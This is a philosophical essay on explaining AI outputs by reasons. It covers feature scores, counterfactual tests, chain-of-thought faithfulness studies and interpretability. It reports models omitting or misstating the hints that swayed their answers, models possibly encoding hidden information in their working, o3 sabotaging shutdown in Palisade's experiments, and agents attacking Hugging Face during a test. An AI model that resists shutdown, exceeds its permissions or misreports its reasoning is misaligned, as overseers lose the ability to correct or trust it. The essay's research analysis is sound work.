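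Baum and colleagues accept that if Herbert's and the program's track records are known and differ, it helps for Herbert to trust whichever has the better one. But it is often hard to establish afterwards who picked the best applicant. Herbert also can't dismiss the disagreement as a rare case, because a program that only ever confirmed his opinion would be no use to him.

To resolve the disagreement, Herbert needs to know whether he and the program disagree about the facts or about what those facts are reasons for. Suppose both have the information that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The program therefore ignores her degree, and it also treats the bribe as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, ignores the degree too but thinks her rich, well-connected family would be good for the company.

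Baum and colleagues use this case to criticise counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome. If Herbert learns only that the program would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he can't tell whether the bribe cancels the value of her Yale degree or counts against her separately. Suppose an applicant needs 7 points, and April's degree is worth 3 and her other merits 5. She scores 5 if the bribe cancels the degree, and 6 if the degree still counts but the program deducts 2 points for the bribe. Either way she fails, and would have scored 8 without the bribe. Herbert could distinguish the two cases by asking what an applicant with the same history would score if her degree earned no points. She would still score 5 if the bribe cancels the degree, but only 3 if the program deducts points for the bribe.

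This is a good argument that Herbert needs to know which facts affected the ranking and how they combined, but it is less clear that he needs the program's motivating reasons. Baum and colleagues define these loosely, as information that plays a certain role in determining the output, and they don't require the program to be aware of it. Someone who doubts that programs have reasons could give Herbert the same information and call it a causal explanation.

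### Graff's dilemma

Graff thinks we should prefer causal explanations, because neither of the two main families of accounts of motivating reasons fits a black-box model. One family, which includes Davidson's account, identifies a motivating reason by the states or dispositions that lead to an action. These must involve a normative attitude, meaning that the agent takes the reason to favour the action. Graff argues that it is unclear how anything in a black-box model could ground such an attitude.

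The other family is interpretative, and Dray's account seems to belong to it. A reason explanation has to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. The explainer must therefore be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought a consideration mattered. We must also assume that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. Graff denies that black-box models, or the methods designed to explain them, meet these conditions.

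**Normative attitudes.** Many explanation methods produce feature scores, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered an output. Suppose one method estimates that April's experience added 0.3 to her rating and her postcode subtracted 0.4. Herbert can conclude that the postcode lowered the rating, but not that the classifier took it to count against her. Heat raises the mercury in a thermometer, but nobody thinks the thermometer takes heat to be a reason for the mercury to rise. Baum and colleagues could reply that a system reasons, in a modest sense, if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions from certain information. But a thermostat has such dispositions too, so Graff's claim seems right for this classifier.

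Now suppose Herbert consults a language model, which advises against April because she lives too far from the office. Herbert tells it that she is about to move nearby, and it withdraws the objection. It treats other applicants who are moving the same way, and it gives distance more weight for a job that starts at six in the morning. On a dispositional account, tendencies like these are a large part of taking distance to count against an applicant, so it is much clearer what could ground a normative attitude in this model. But the model might simply give way whenever a user disagrees. Herbert could check by replying instead that April plays the violin. If the model withdraws the objection then too, it probably wasn't weighing the distance.

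**Normative why-questions.** If Herbert asks why April's postcode should count against her, the feature scores don't explain why. A developer might say that people from her area did badly in the training data, which explains how the classifier acquired the association but gives no reason to rely on it. Zerilli discusses a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because the wolves in its training photographs generally had snow behind them. He puts its reasoning in the first person: "I believe that snow in an image indicates a wolf". We could suggest that it believes this because wolves live in cold places, but we have no evidence that the network represents where wolves live.

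A language model will answer such questions for as long as anyone asks them. It can say that a long commute tires people, that tired managers make mistakes, and that this job involves a lot of driving. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's accounts of its own output are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect how the model produced it.

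This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that the answers are always wrong. A person's explanation also comes from a later process than the decision, and it may still be correct. On an interpretative account, we can check the answers against the rest of what the model does. If it objects to April because of tiredness, it should object less to someone who can sleep on a long train journey. The feature scores gave Herbert nothing to check in this way. Whether a language model's answers are accurate is an empirical question.

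A parole classifier's only aim is to assign scores, and knowing this doesn't help us see what might be good about its decisions. A parole officer may want to protect the public or give a remorseful man another chance, and these concerns help us understand her decision even if we think it was mistaken. Zerilli counts the classifier's lack of ulterior motives as an advantage, since it can't be secretly helping a friend, but the classifier also lacks the officer's good motives.

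A language model expresses recognisable concerns. It may say that it doesn't want a stranger to turn up at someone's home, and act accordingly in many different conversations. But it can express other concerns just as readily. If a developer instructs it to play a data broker, it may speak of its duty to paying customers. We can more confidently attribute a concern for privacy to the model if it keeps protecting private people when it plays other characters.

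Graff raises a deeper doubt in *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a 2026 doctoral thesis. He argues that AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", an idea he takes from Wittgenstein. This has some force in the flowers case, since the assistant has no home and has never been afraid of a visitor. But his claim is about moral reasons. It is harder to see why an assistant would need to share our form of life to plan a museum visit for Sunday because the museum is closed on Monday.

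Some of the philosophers Graff criticises have continued to defend reason explanations. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues observe that people rely on AI systems because they perform well, and argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons. In the programme for Utrecht University's March 2026 workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, Schmidt, Baum and Speith add that such explanations can describe what actually drives the outputs and are not just convenient fictions. Good performance is some evidence that a system responds to relevant facts, but it is not enough by itself to show that the system has reasons, because a reliable thermostat also performs well.

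### After-the-fact explanations

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object to methods that explain a black-box model's outputs by approximating the model after the fact. They argue that a good explanation should give motivating reasons, and that these methods give normative reasons at most.

LIME is a method for explaining a model's decisions. Suppose a bank's model denies Steve a loan. LIME builds a much simpler model, whose graph is a straight line, that would also deny him the loan, and uses the numbers in the simpler model to explain the decision. For example, it might tell Steve how much more he would have had to earn. If the graph of the bank's model is curved, the line can fit it for applicants with incomes close to Steve's, but not for everyone. Say the bank's score is the square of an applicant's income in units of $10,000. The line for Steve, who earns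 $20,000, rises by 4 points for each extra $10,000, while the line for Stacey, who earns $50,000, rises by 10. Steve's line would give Stacey a score of 16, but the bank gives her 25.

Another method, SHAP, uses an idea from game theory for dividing a joint cost fairly. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Alice and Bob share a ride that costs $20. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob adds $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15 and adding Alice adds $5. Alice's share is the average of what she adds in each case, (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50, and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50. SHAP treats an applicant's features as the passengers and divides the prediction among them. The shares may be fair, but we can't learn from them how the model computed the prediction, just as we can't learn from Alice's and Bob's shares who actually booked the ride.

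However, "normative reasons at most" does not seem to quite describe what these methods yield. LIME revealed that the network used snow to identify wolves. Snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf, but the discovery was useful because snow had influenced the output. The slope of Steve's line is also informative, since it correctly predicts the effect of a small rise in his income. So these methods can give evidence about causes, although a cause need not be a reason of either kind.

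Babic and colleagues conclude that we should ask whether a system is justifiable, and that we can trust a reliable and justifiable model without being able to explain it. Doctors, for example, prescribe paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. In American federal courts, an appeals judge looks for errors in a trial judge's stated reasons and doesn't try to discover the trial judge's true motives. Understanding a system also isn't enough to make us trust it. If a perfectly transparent program for allocating donated organs cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, we would trust it less once we understood it.

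This is persuasive for organ allocation, where the fairness of the resulting distribution may matter most. It is less persuasive in April's case. If the program rejected her because of her race, the company could still justify the decision by pointing out that another applicant had more experience. That justification might be sound, but it wouldn't answer her complaint, which is about what led to the rejection.

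### Giving a reason as a commitment

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, challenges the comparison between opaque machines and opaque people. People who give reasons for a decision often regulate themselves afterwards so that their thoughts and actions confirm what they said. Suppose Herbert tells an applicant that he rejected her because she had too little experience. He may be wrong about his motives, but he now has to apply the same standard to the next applicant or look like a hypocrite. His explanation can therefore help us predict what he will do even if it was false when he gave it. Peters argues that AI explanation systems don't regulate themselves in this way, and that people who expect them to may be misled.

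The objection clearly holds for a classifier with feature scores. The program that reports the scores doesn't alter the classifier, which will treat the next applicant the same way whatever the report contains.

With a language model the case is less clear, because its stated reason becomes part of the text from which it computes its next words. If its reply to Herbert includes an objection to long commutes, it may well produce the same objection to the next applicant in that conversation. This is a form of regulation, but it can end with the conversation. Another user who asks about the same applicants the next day may get a different reason and a different ranking. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and a stated reason could have more lasting effects if the notes included it.

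It is also doubtful whether the model regulates itself to keep to its word. In its training text, people who give a reason usually go on to say things that fit it, so a model could stay consistent by continuing the pattern. We could test this by putting pressure on the model to contradict itself. For example, Herbert could say that he would rather hire someone with a long commute after all. A person who had given her honest opinion might accept his decision while repeating her concern, but a model that only fits its words to the conversation may instead list advantages of long commutes.

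The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks commitment is central to giving a reason. A parrot might learn to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, but it doesn't thereby commit itself to the thing being coloured or rule out its being green. On Brandom's view, someone who gives a reason takes on commitments of this kind. She must be entitled to them, and she can lose that entitlement if they turn out to be incompatible with something else she accepts. She then has to revise or withdraw what she said.

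*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies this standard to a language model. Muhammad takes Claude Sonnet's short answer to whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and asks whether a model that explains itself is giving reasons or only producing "reason-shaped prose".

In the flowers example, an assistant that won't share an address because the person has not agreed is also committed to withholding her phone number. If the user shows that she has published her address on her own website, the assistant is no longer entitled to its reason. It should then withdraw the reason or find a better one, for instance that it can't tell whether the website is genuine. The assistant fails Brandom's standard in practice if it gives out the phone number while still withholding the address for that reason, or if it keeps repeating that she has not agreed after seeing the website.

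An assistant could pass all these tests without being answerable for what it said. For Brandom, commitment is a social status that depends partly on how other people treat the speaker. We hold Herbert to his word by criticising him when he breaks it, and he may lose his colleagues' trust or his job. If an airline's assistant promises a refund, the passenger will demand the money from the airline. This suggests that a model can keep track of commitments that bind the company deploying it rather than the model. Keeping track matters more for explaining an output, since what the assistant does next depends on it.

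### Beliefs, desires and the chat game

All this leaves open whether a language model has the beliefs and desires that a reason explanation normally attributes. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that the evidence is better for beliefs than for desires. They reviewed the main philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something and concluded, partly from research on the internal workings of networks, that language models satisfy important conditions of each. They also rejected the argument that a model can't represent the world because it has no senses.

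Goldstein and Levinstein were less sure that models have stable dispositions to act, which desires and intentions require. Someone who wants to protect other people's privacy tends to do so in many situations and by different means. If an assistant protects it only when a request is worded in a certain way, it may represent that a person has not consented, but not want anything as a result. Goldstein and Levinstein found some evidence of suitable dispositions in experiments in which models play strategic games, but considered it inconclusive.

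Keith Frankish, another philosopher, proposed in the same year that we think of a language model as playing a "chat game", in which the aim is to respond as a human participant in the conversation might. On this view, we can explain what the model writes by attributing an aim to it, but a much narrower one than its words suggest. If the assistant writes that the person's privacy matters, its reason is that the remark suits the conversation. Similarly, an actor who says "I love you" on stage has a reason for saying it, which need not be that he loves anyone.

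Frankish's proposal would explain why a model can defend privacy in one conversation and a data broker's profits in another. It fits less well when a model does more than chat. Suppose a user lets an assistant order flowers through a florist's website, which offers a discount to customers who let it share the recipient's address with advertisers. The assistant turns down the discount, though nobody has mentioned privacy and the user would never have noticed if it had accepted. This choice is harder to explain as a suitable remark in a conversation. Concern for the recipient would explain it more directly, although a habit of rejecting all such offers would produce the same choice.

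## Testing whether a stated or attributed reason made the difference

To test whether the assistant turned down the florist's discount out of habit, we could offer it a discount that doesn't involve sharing anyone's address. If it accepts this one and still turns down the other, it doesn't reject every discount. This is a counterfactual test. If a reason explains an output, removing that reason while keeping everything else the same should change the output, and changing details irrelevant to the reason should not. If the assistant was protecting the recipient, it should turn down the florist's original discount whether the user orders tulips or roses.

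Because models sample their outputs, the test has to compare response rates over many runs. If an assistant declines a request with probability 0.88, it will decline on exactly one of two runs of the same prompt about 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12), so one changed response proves little. If it declines 88 times out of 100 before we change the prompt and 10 times out of 100 afterwards, the change almost certainly made a difference.

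### Four changes to the flowers request

Suppose the assistant in the flowers case has a contact record with the person's home address, her phone number and a note that she has not agreed to share either. The assistant declines to give the user the address. We can change the prompt in four ways, one at a time, and see which explanations predict the results.

| Change to the prompt | Privacy norm | Flat rule about addresses | Trigger phrase | Cautious character |
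|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note says that she has agreed | complies | declines | declines | complies |
| The user asks where she lives, without the words "home address" | declines | declines | complies | declines |
| The user asks for her phone number | declines | complies | complies | declines |
| The prompt tells the assistant to play a reckless gossip | declines | declines | declines | complies |

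If the assistant complies once the person has agreed, we can rule out the flat rule and the trigger phrase, since the request still asks for an address and contains the phrase. If it keeps declining, we can rule out the privacy norm, and probably the cautious character too. If it declines when asked where she lives, the words "home address" did not cause the refusal.

The phone number test is less decisive. If the assistant withholds the number, a rule about addresses can't explain everything it does, but it might have separate flat rules for addresses and phone numbers. If the assistant still declines when playing a gossip, we can rule out the cautious character as the explanation. If it complies, a privacy norm may still have guided the original refusal, but that norm is not authoritative, because an instruction to play a part overrode it.

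None of the four changes could rule out the reward explanation, because it makes no predictions until someone specifies what the raters rewarded. It makes the same predictions as the privacy norm if they rewarded refusals that protect people who have not agreed, and as the flat rule if they rewarded any refusal that mentioned an address.

### Where the test fails

The test can miss a reason when there are two and each is enough by itself. Suppose the person has not agreed, and the user also mentions wanting to frighten her. If we change the note to say that the person has agreed, the assistant still declines because the user wants to frighten her. If we instead delete the mention of frightening her, the assistant still declines because she has not agreed. We might wrongly conclude that neither reason made a difference.

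We can partly solve this by also removing both reasons at once. If the assistant complies only then, each reason was sufficient for refusal. But we still don't know what happened when both were present. The assistant may have taken both into account, or the threat may have determined the refusal before consent had any effect. To find out, we would probably need evidence from inside the network.

The test can also mislead us when an edit changes more than one thing. A note that the person has agreed to share her address also makes the user seem more like a friend. An instruction to play a gossip changes the character, but it also comes close to telling the assistant to reveal secrets. We can check for this with a comparison edit that changes the words in a similar way without changing the reason, such as a note that the person has agreed to receive a newsletter. If the assistant then gives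 out the address just as often, it was reacting to the word "agreed" and not to her consent. We can also express her consent in several ways that have little else in common, such as a forwarded email or a signed form.

### Explanations a person would give

Some early research on explaining AI systems did not require explanations to pass such a test. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) introduced "AI rationalization", which explains a system's behaviour as if a human had done the same thing. They argued that people often can't access the real reasons for their own behaviour and make up plausible ones on the spot, which others accept as giving some insight. They said that AI rationalizations need not reflect how the system really made its decision, and expected them to be quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand.

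Ehsan and colleagues tried this on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to get past cars and across a river on floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud as they played, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a remark. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar that generates similar remarks, and trained a network to translate moves into them. On three versions of the game, the network produced the right kind of remark for 69% to 80% of moves, compared with at most about 20% for always choosing the most common kind.

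In a second experiment, 53 people watched videos of three robots that moved identically. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. The robot that gave rationalizations received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, and one participant felt able to get into its mind.

The network received only the state of the game before the move, the move itself and the state afterwards, so it had no information about how the game-playing program chose its moves. If we replaced the program with one that made the same moves from a memorised list, every rationalization would stay the same. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the rationalizations suit the situation, and the rankings measure how much people like them.

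Later researchers did not always keep this distinction. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on language-processing systems, uses "rationalization" interchangeably with "explanation" and suggests that a reader can learn from a model's rationale how it made its decision. In one example, the model has to choose whether a man preparing for a long hike puts his food in a recycling centre, a house or a backpack. The rationale for choosing the backpack is that it is used to carry food and supplies. This is a good reason, but it would be equally good if the model had chosen the backpack because it was the last option.

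### Planting a reason

A stated reason is hard to check when nobody knows what caused the output, so researchers can plant a cause themselves and see whether the model mentions it. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They added features to the prompt that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought, the working they wrote before answering.

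Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the method to reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working at length. Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, training led a model to exploit hints more often, but it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This makes sense if the training rewarded only the final answer, because mentioning the hint would then have earned the model nothing.

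Young's own study is much larger. It covers 12 models whose weights are publicly available and 498 questions with four options each. Young asked every model every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. For example, one hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had chosen it in a previous conversation, and a third claimed that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and calculated

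faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose working acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

For the five hints that consisted of added text, models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases (7,161 of 10,276 answers). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. The number of parameters a model used for each token had almost no relation to its rate.

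These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the figures above, Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the working relied on the hint to reach the answer. A second method accepted any working that contained a phrase such as "the professor said", and used a panel of three models to judge the rest. This raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. So the models almost always mentioned the professor, but the judge found that the working relied on the professor's opinion only about half the time. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then argues for B on other grounds has mentioned the hint without acknowledging its influence.

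The wording of the hints matters too. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, compared with the 39% that Chen and colleagues found for the same model, and Young thinks this is partly because the new hints were more explicit. Young also mentions a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds generally, a test that uses only misleading hints will overstate how often models acknowledge hints.

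Some of the influenced answers may also have changed by chance. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, so Young could not tell how often its answers would have changed anyway. Suppose that any change to the prompt changes 5% of answers, spread evenly over the other three options. About 1.7% of answers would then move to the hinted option by coincidence. For the hint about an earlier conversation, this would be about 100 of the 650 influenced answers. Models would have been right not to mention the hint in those cases, and the rate at which they mentioned it in the remaining cases could be as high as 42%, compared with 35.5% across all 650. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence would show how large this effect is.

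Young also compared the working with the final answer the user sees by searching both for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the working mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. That seems too strong, because the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply would leave out most of the working anyway. Whatever the reason for the omission, a user who reads only the final answer will not learn about the hint.

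### Reasons left out and reasons made up

A model that doesn't acknowledge a hint may have left out a reason or made one up. Suppose we ask which metal conducts electricity best and add that a professor believes it is copper. The model answers "copper" (the right answer is silver) and writes that copper is the usual choice for wiring. If the point about wiring helped produce the answer, the model gave one of its reasons and left out another, the professor's opinion. If the model would have answered "copper" regardless of what it wrote about wiring, it made that reason up. Both cases are unfaithful by Young's measure.

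In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that many of these cases are omissions. They gave hints to three small language models and found that when a model switched to the hinted answer, its working left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They then replaced that working with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their experiments, and 60% of the time in one. When the answer changed, the working had made a difference even though it did not mention the hint.

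When the answer did not change, the working may still have contributed to it. The hint remained in the prompt and may have been enough without the working, just as the threat was enough without the missing consent.

Zaman and Srivastava avoid this problem with causal mediation analysis, which varies the hint and the working separately. Suppose the model gives "copper" a probability of 0.10 with no hint and its original working. Adding the hint but keeping the original working raises the probability to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Leaving out the hint but pasting in the working that the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30 through the working. For the professor hint, they found an indirect effect above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, though the models never acknowledged the professor in their working. When the hint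 was a hidden label containing the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the working mostly justified an answer the label had already determined.

They also had each model write up to 128 answers and estimated the chance that at least one of several would acknowledge the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts. A model that acknowledges the hint 13% of the time, for any reason, would do so at least once in 16 attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, so the increase doesn't show that the models leave the hint out for lack of space, as they claim. For two other hints, the chance hardly grew. Zaman and Srivastava think random variation would not explain this, but it could if the models hardly ever acknowledged those hints. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance after 16 attempts is still only 3%. The mediation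 results are better evidence than these estimates.

Omitting a reason can mislead a user as badly as inventing one. If she reads only that copper is the usual choice for wiring, she may think the model and the professor reached the same answer independently. But the model's answer is no extra evidence that the professor is right, because it would have been different if the professor had named another metal.

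There is also evidence that models make false claims about their own prompts, which is worse than leaving something out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions reasoning models that wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although a hint had influenced their answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. One sign was a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions and supporting it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether a town's museum is older than its library, and "yes" again when asked whether the library is older than the museum. If it cites the museum's architecture the first time and the library's founding charter the second, a habit of saying "yes" explains both answers better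 than either argument does.

### When the answer depends on the working

Sarkar holds that asking for an answer and an explanation in the same prompt does not ground the explanation any better in how the model produced the answer. That seems right when the explanation comes after the answer, but it is too strong when the working comes first. In that case the model computes its answer from both the question and the working, and the mediation experiments show that the working can change the answer.

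For some tasks, a model needs to write out intermediate steps. Recent models, for example, must have relied on their written calculations to follow Bayes' rule. A model probably also needs written steps for a long proof or a plan with dozens of steps, where each step uses the results of earlier ones. If a model multiplies two long numbers on the page and we change a digit in an intermediate result, the final product should change accordingly.

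A model can write several pages in support of an answer that a hint had already fixed, so length alone does not show that the model needed its working. Young reports Chen and colleagues' finding that working tended to be longer when it did not acknowledge a hint. Among Young's 12 models, OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest working, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and had a faithfulness rate of 56.9%. GPT-OSS-120B had a median of 951 tokens and a rate of 84.9%.

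A better method is to change the working and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' working short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. How much the answers depended on the working varied considerably between tasks, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the correct answer after some of these changes. Paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on the meaning of the working or on its exact wording. Researchers have shown that a model can encode information in its working that human readers can't see. If the answer survives cuts but not a paraphrase, the exact wording may be affecting the answer in a way that a reader would miss.

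Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can leave out a reason that influenced the answer. For example, an assistant might need three pages of correct calculation to choose the cheapest supplier for a florist, but consider only suppliers from a list that the user said her boss preferred. The calculation explains why the assistant chose that supplier from the list, but not why it ignored suppliers that weren't on the list.

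### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Observers also attribute reasons to models that the models have not stated. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a message that requesting the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation is that it was trying to preserve itself. Another is that it was trying to finish the problems and its instructions did not make clear which task took priority.

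Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, re-examined the behaviour later that year, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown message, so even looking around the file system first counted against it. They ran at least 1,000 trials of each version:

- With instructions that did not mention a shutdown, Gemini complied 7% of the time.
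- When the instructions warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, it did so 84% of the time.
- When they also made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time.
- It still complied every time when the instructions added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.
- With the original instructions, it also complied every time if the request to shut down came after it had submitted its answers.

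The last two results are the most informative. If Gemini had resisted to preserve itself, the threat of being wiped should have made it resist more, and it should have kept resisting after finishing the problems. If it resisted so that it could finish the problems, it had no reason to resist once they were done. Its working also supports this second explanation, because whenever it failed to comply after being warned, it wrote that it had to complete its task or save its progress. But the experiments with hints show that working can leave out reasons, so the changes in behaviour are stronger evidence.

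The rewording itself proves less. A model with some desire to preserve itself but a stronger disposition to obey clear instructions would also comply every time. Besides giving the shutdown priority, the new instructions also told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the increase in compliance from 84% to 100% may therefore come from the clearer explanation of how to comply.

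Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment was too sensitive to its instructions to be good evidence of a desire to survive, but they did not claim to have ruled out self-preservation. Even 1,000 trials without resistance can't rule out a rare behaviour, because a model that resisted 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 1,000 trials.

Other wordings worked less well. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade tried an instruction that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", and found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't end it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wordings in their own version of the experiment and found them less effective than their own wording. These results count against unclear priorities as a complete explanation, since it is hard to state a priority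 more clearly than Palisade did. In a later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

That paper describes models that subvert a shutdown to complete a task, which fits Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results. But a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems still treats staying switched on as a means to an end, and it could do the same with many other tasks. Wanting to finish the problems is a different reason from wanting to survive, but it does not show that the resistance was only a misunderstanding.

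METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR points out that they could already produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. This is good evidence against theft as the main motive, but METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and these were often unreliable. METR also could not query the main model involved to see what that model would have done if it had known how the scorer worked.

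## Reading reasons from inside the network

We sometimes can't tell from behavioural tests which reasons produced an output, as when the person's lack of consent and the user's wish to frighten her were each enough for a refusal. A researcher who can look inside the network has more evidence. For each input, the network uses weights that stay the same across requests to compute a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that occurs with something recognisable, such as a mention of a bridge. In an intervention, a researcher changes some activations partway through a run and observes the effect on the output.

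Like the engineer's full record of a refusal, a list of activations is not a reason explanation. To get from the list to "The assistant declined because she had not agreed", a researcher has to find a state of the network that represents the lack of consent, show that it contributed to the refusal, and show that the network used it in a way that fits what it represents.

### When activations represent something

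Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take over three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for activations to represent a property. If the property is that the person has not agreed, the conditions are roughly these:

- **Information.** The activations vary with whether she has agreed, so that a small program called a probe could learn to tell from them.
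- **Use.** If a researcher removes this information from the activations, the model does worse at its task. For example, it starts giving out the addresses of people who have not agreed.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong. If a researcher copies them from a conversation in which the person has not agreed into one in which she has, the model becomes more likely to treat her as not having agreed.

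These conditions exclude activations that correlate with consent but don't affect refusals. They still allow the deviant chain in which a lack of consent leads the assistant to write "stalker", which then triggers a refusal. The activations at the start of that chain meet the conditions because they carry the information, affect the refusals and can be wrong. To exclude the chain, the researcher could strengthen those activations and check that refusals rise much more when a stranger asks for the address than when the user already has it.

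An explanation can also predict every output and still describe the wrong steps. One program might multiply 17 by 23 by adding 17 × 20 and 17 × 3. Another might take the number halfway between them, 20, and compute 20² − 3². Both get 391, and the two methods agree for every pair of numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call a description of the first method "behaviourally faithful" to the second program, because the outputs match. It is not "explanatorily faithful", which requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the network's activations at each layer. (Neither term is about the faithfulness of a stated reason.)

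Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for explanations of the second kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by four requirements. An explanation must be about the neural network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace an unbroken causal chain, and be falsifiable. They contrast these explanations with ones that cite general laws or a purpose. So "it declined in order to protect her" is not a mechanistic explanation, although it may be true of a refusal that also has a mechanistic explanation. The mechanism can supply the causal link that Davidson required, but we still need to say what the steps were about and why they favoured refusing.

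Because the explanation must be about the network, it leaves out the program that samples tokens and any tools the assistant uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such explanations may not be enough where a system's behaviour depends on much besides the network. They point out that the right level of detail depends on what we want the explanation for, and that a network may use concepts no human could understand. They conjecture that most of what matters in a network's behaviour is understandable, but offer no argument for this. If an assistant refused a request because of a property we have no concept for, we might find the mechanism and still be unable to state the reason.

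### The reasons vector of a neuron

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) propose a way to calculate how strongly a single neuron in a neural network "speaks for" a proposition. They use Leitgeb's mathematical theory of reasons for belief, which treats reasons like forces. For example, black clouds and a weather forecast can both be reasons to believe that it will rain, and their strengths add up. A strong reason for a proposition should also raise its probability considerably. Leitgeb turns these ideas into axioms and proves that they determine the mathematics completely, except for the choice of a unit.

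To apply the theory, we choose a set of situations, which Hornischer and Leitgeb call possible worlds, and run the network once in each. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. Suppose we try four requests and find these activations for one neuron:

| Request | Activation *r* | *e*ʳ |
|---|---|---|
| Home address, has not agreed | 2 | 7.39 |
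| Phone number, has not agreed | 1 | 2.72 |
| Home address, has agreed | 0 | 1.00 |
| Phone number, has agreed | −1 | 0.37 |

We begin by giving each request a probability of 1/4. To update on the neuron, we multiply each probability by *e*ʳ and rescale so that they add up to 1. The probability that the person has not agreed rises from 0.5 to (7.39 + 2.72)/11.48, or 0.88. The neuron's strength for a proposition is

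strength = ½ log(odds after the update / odds before it).

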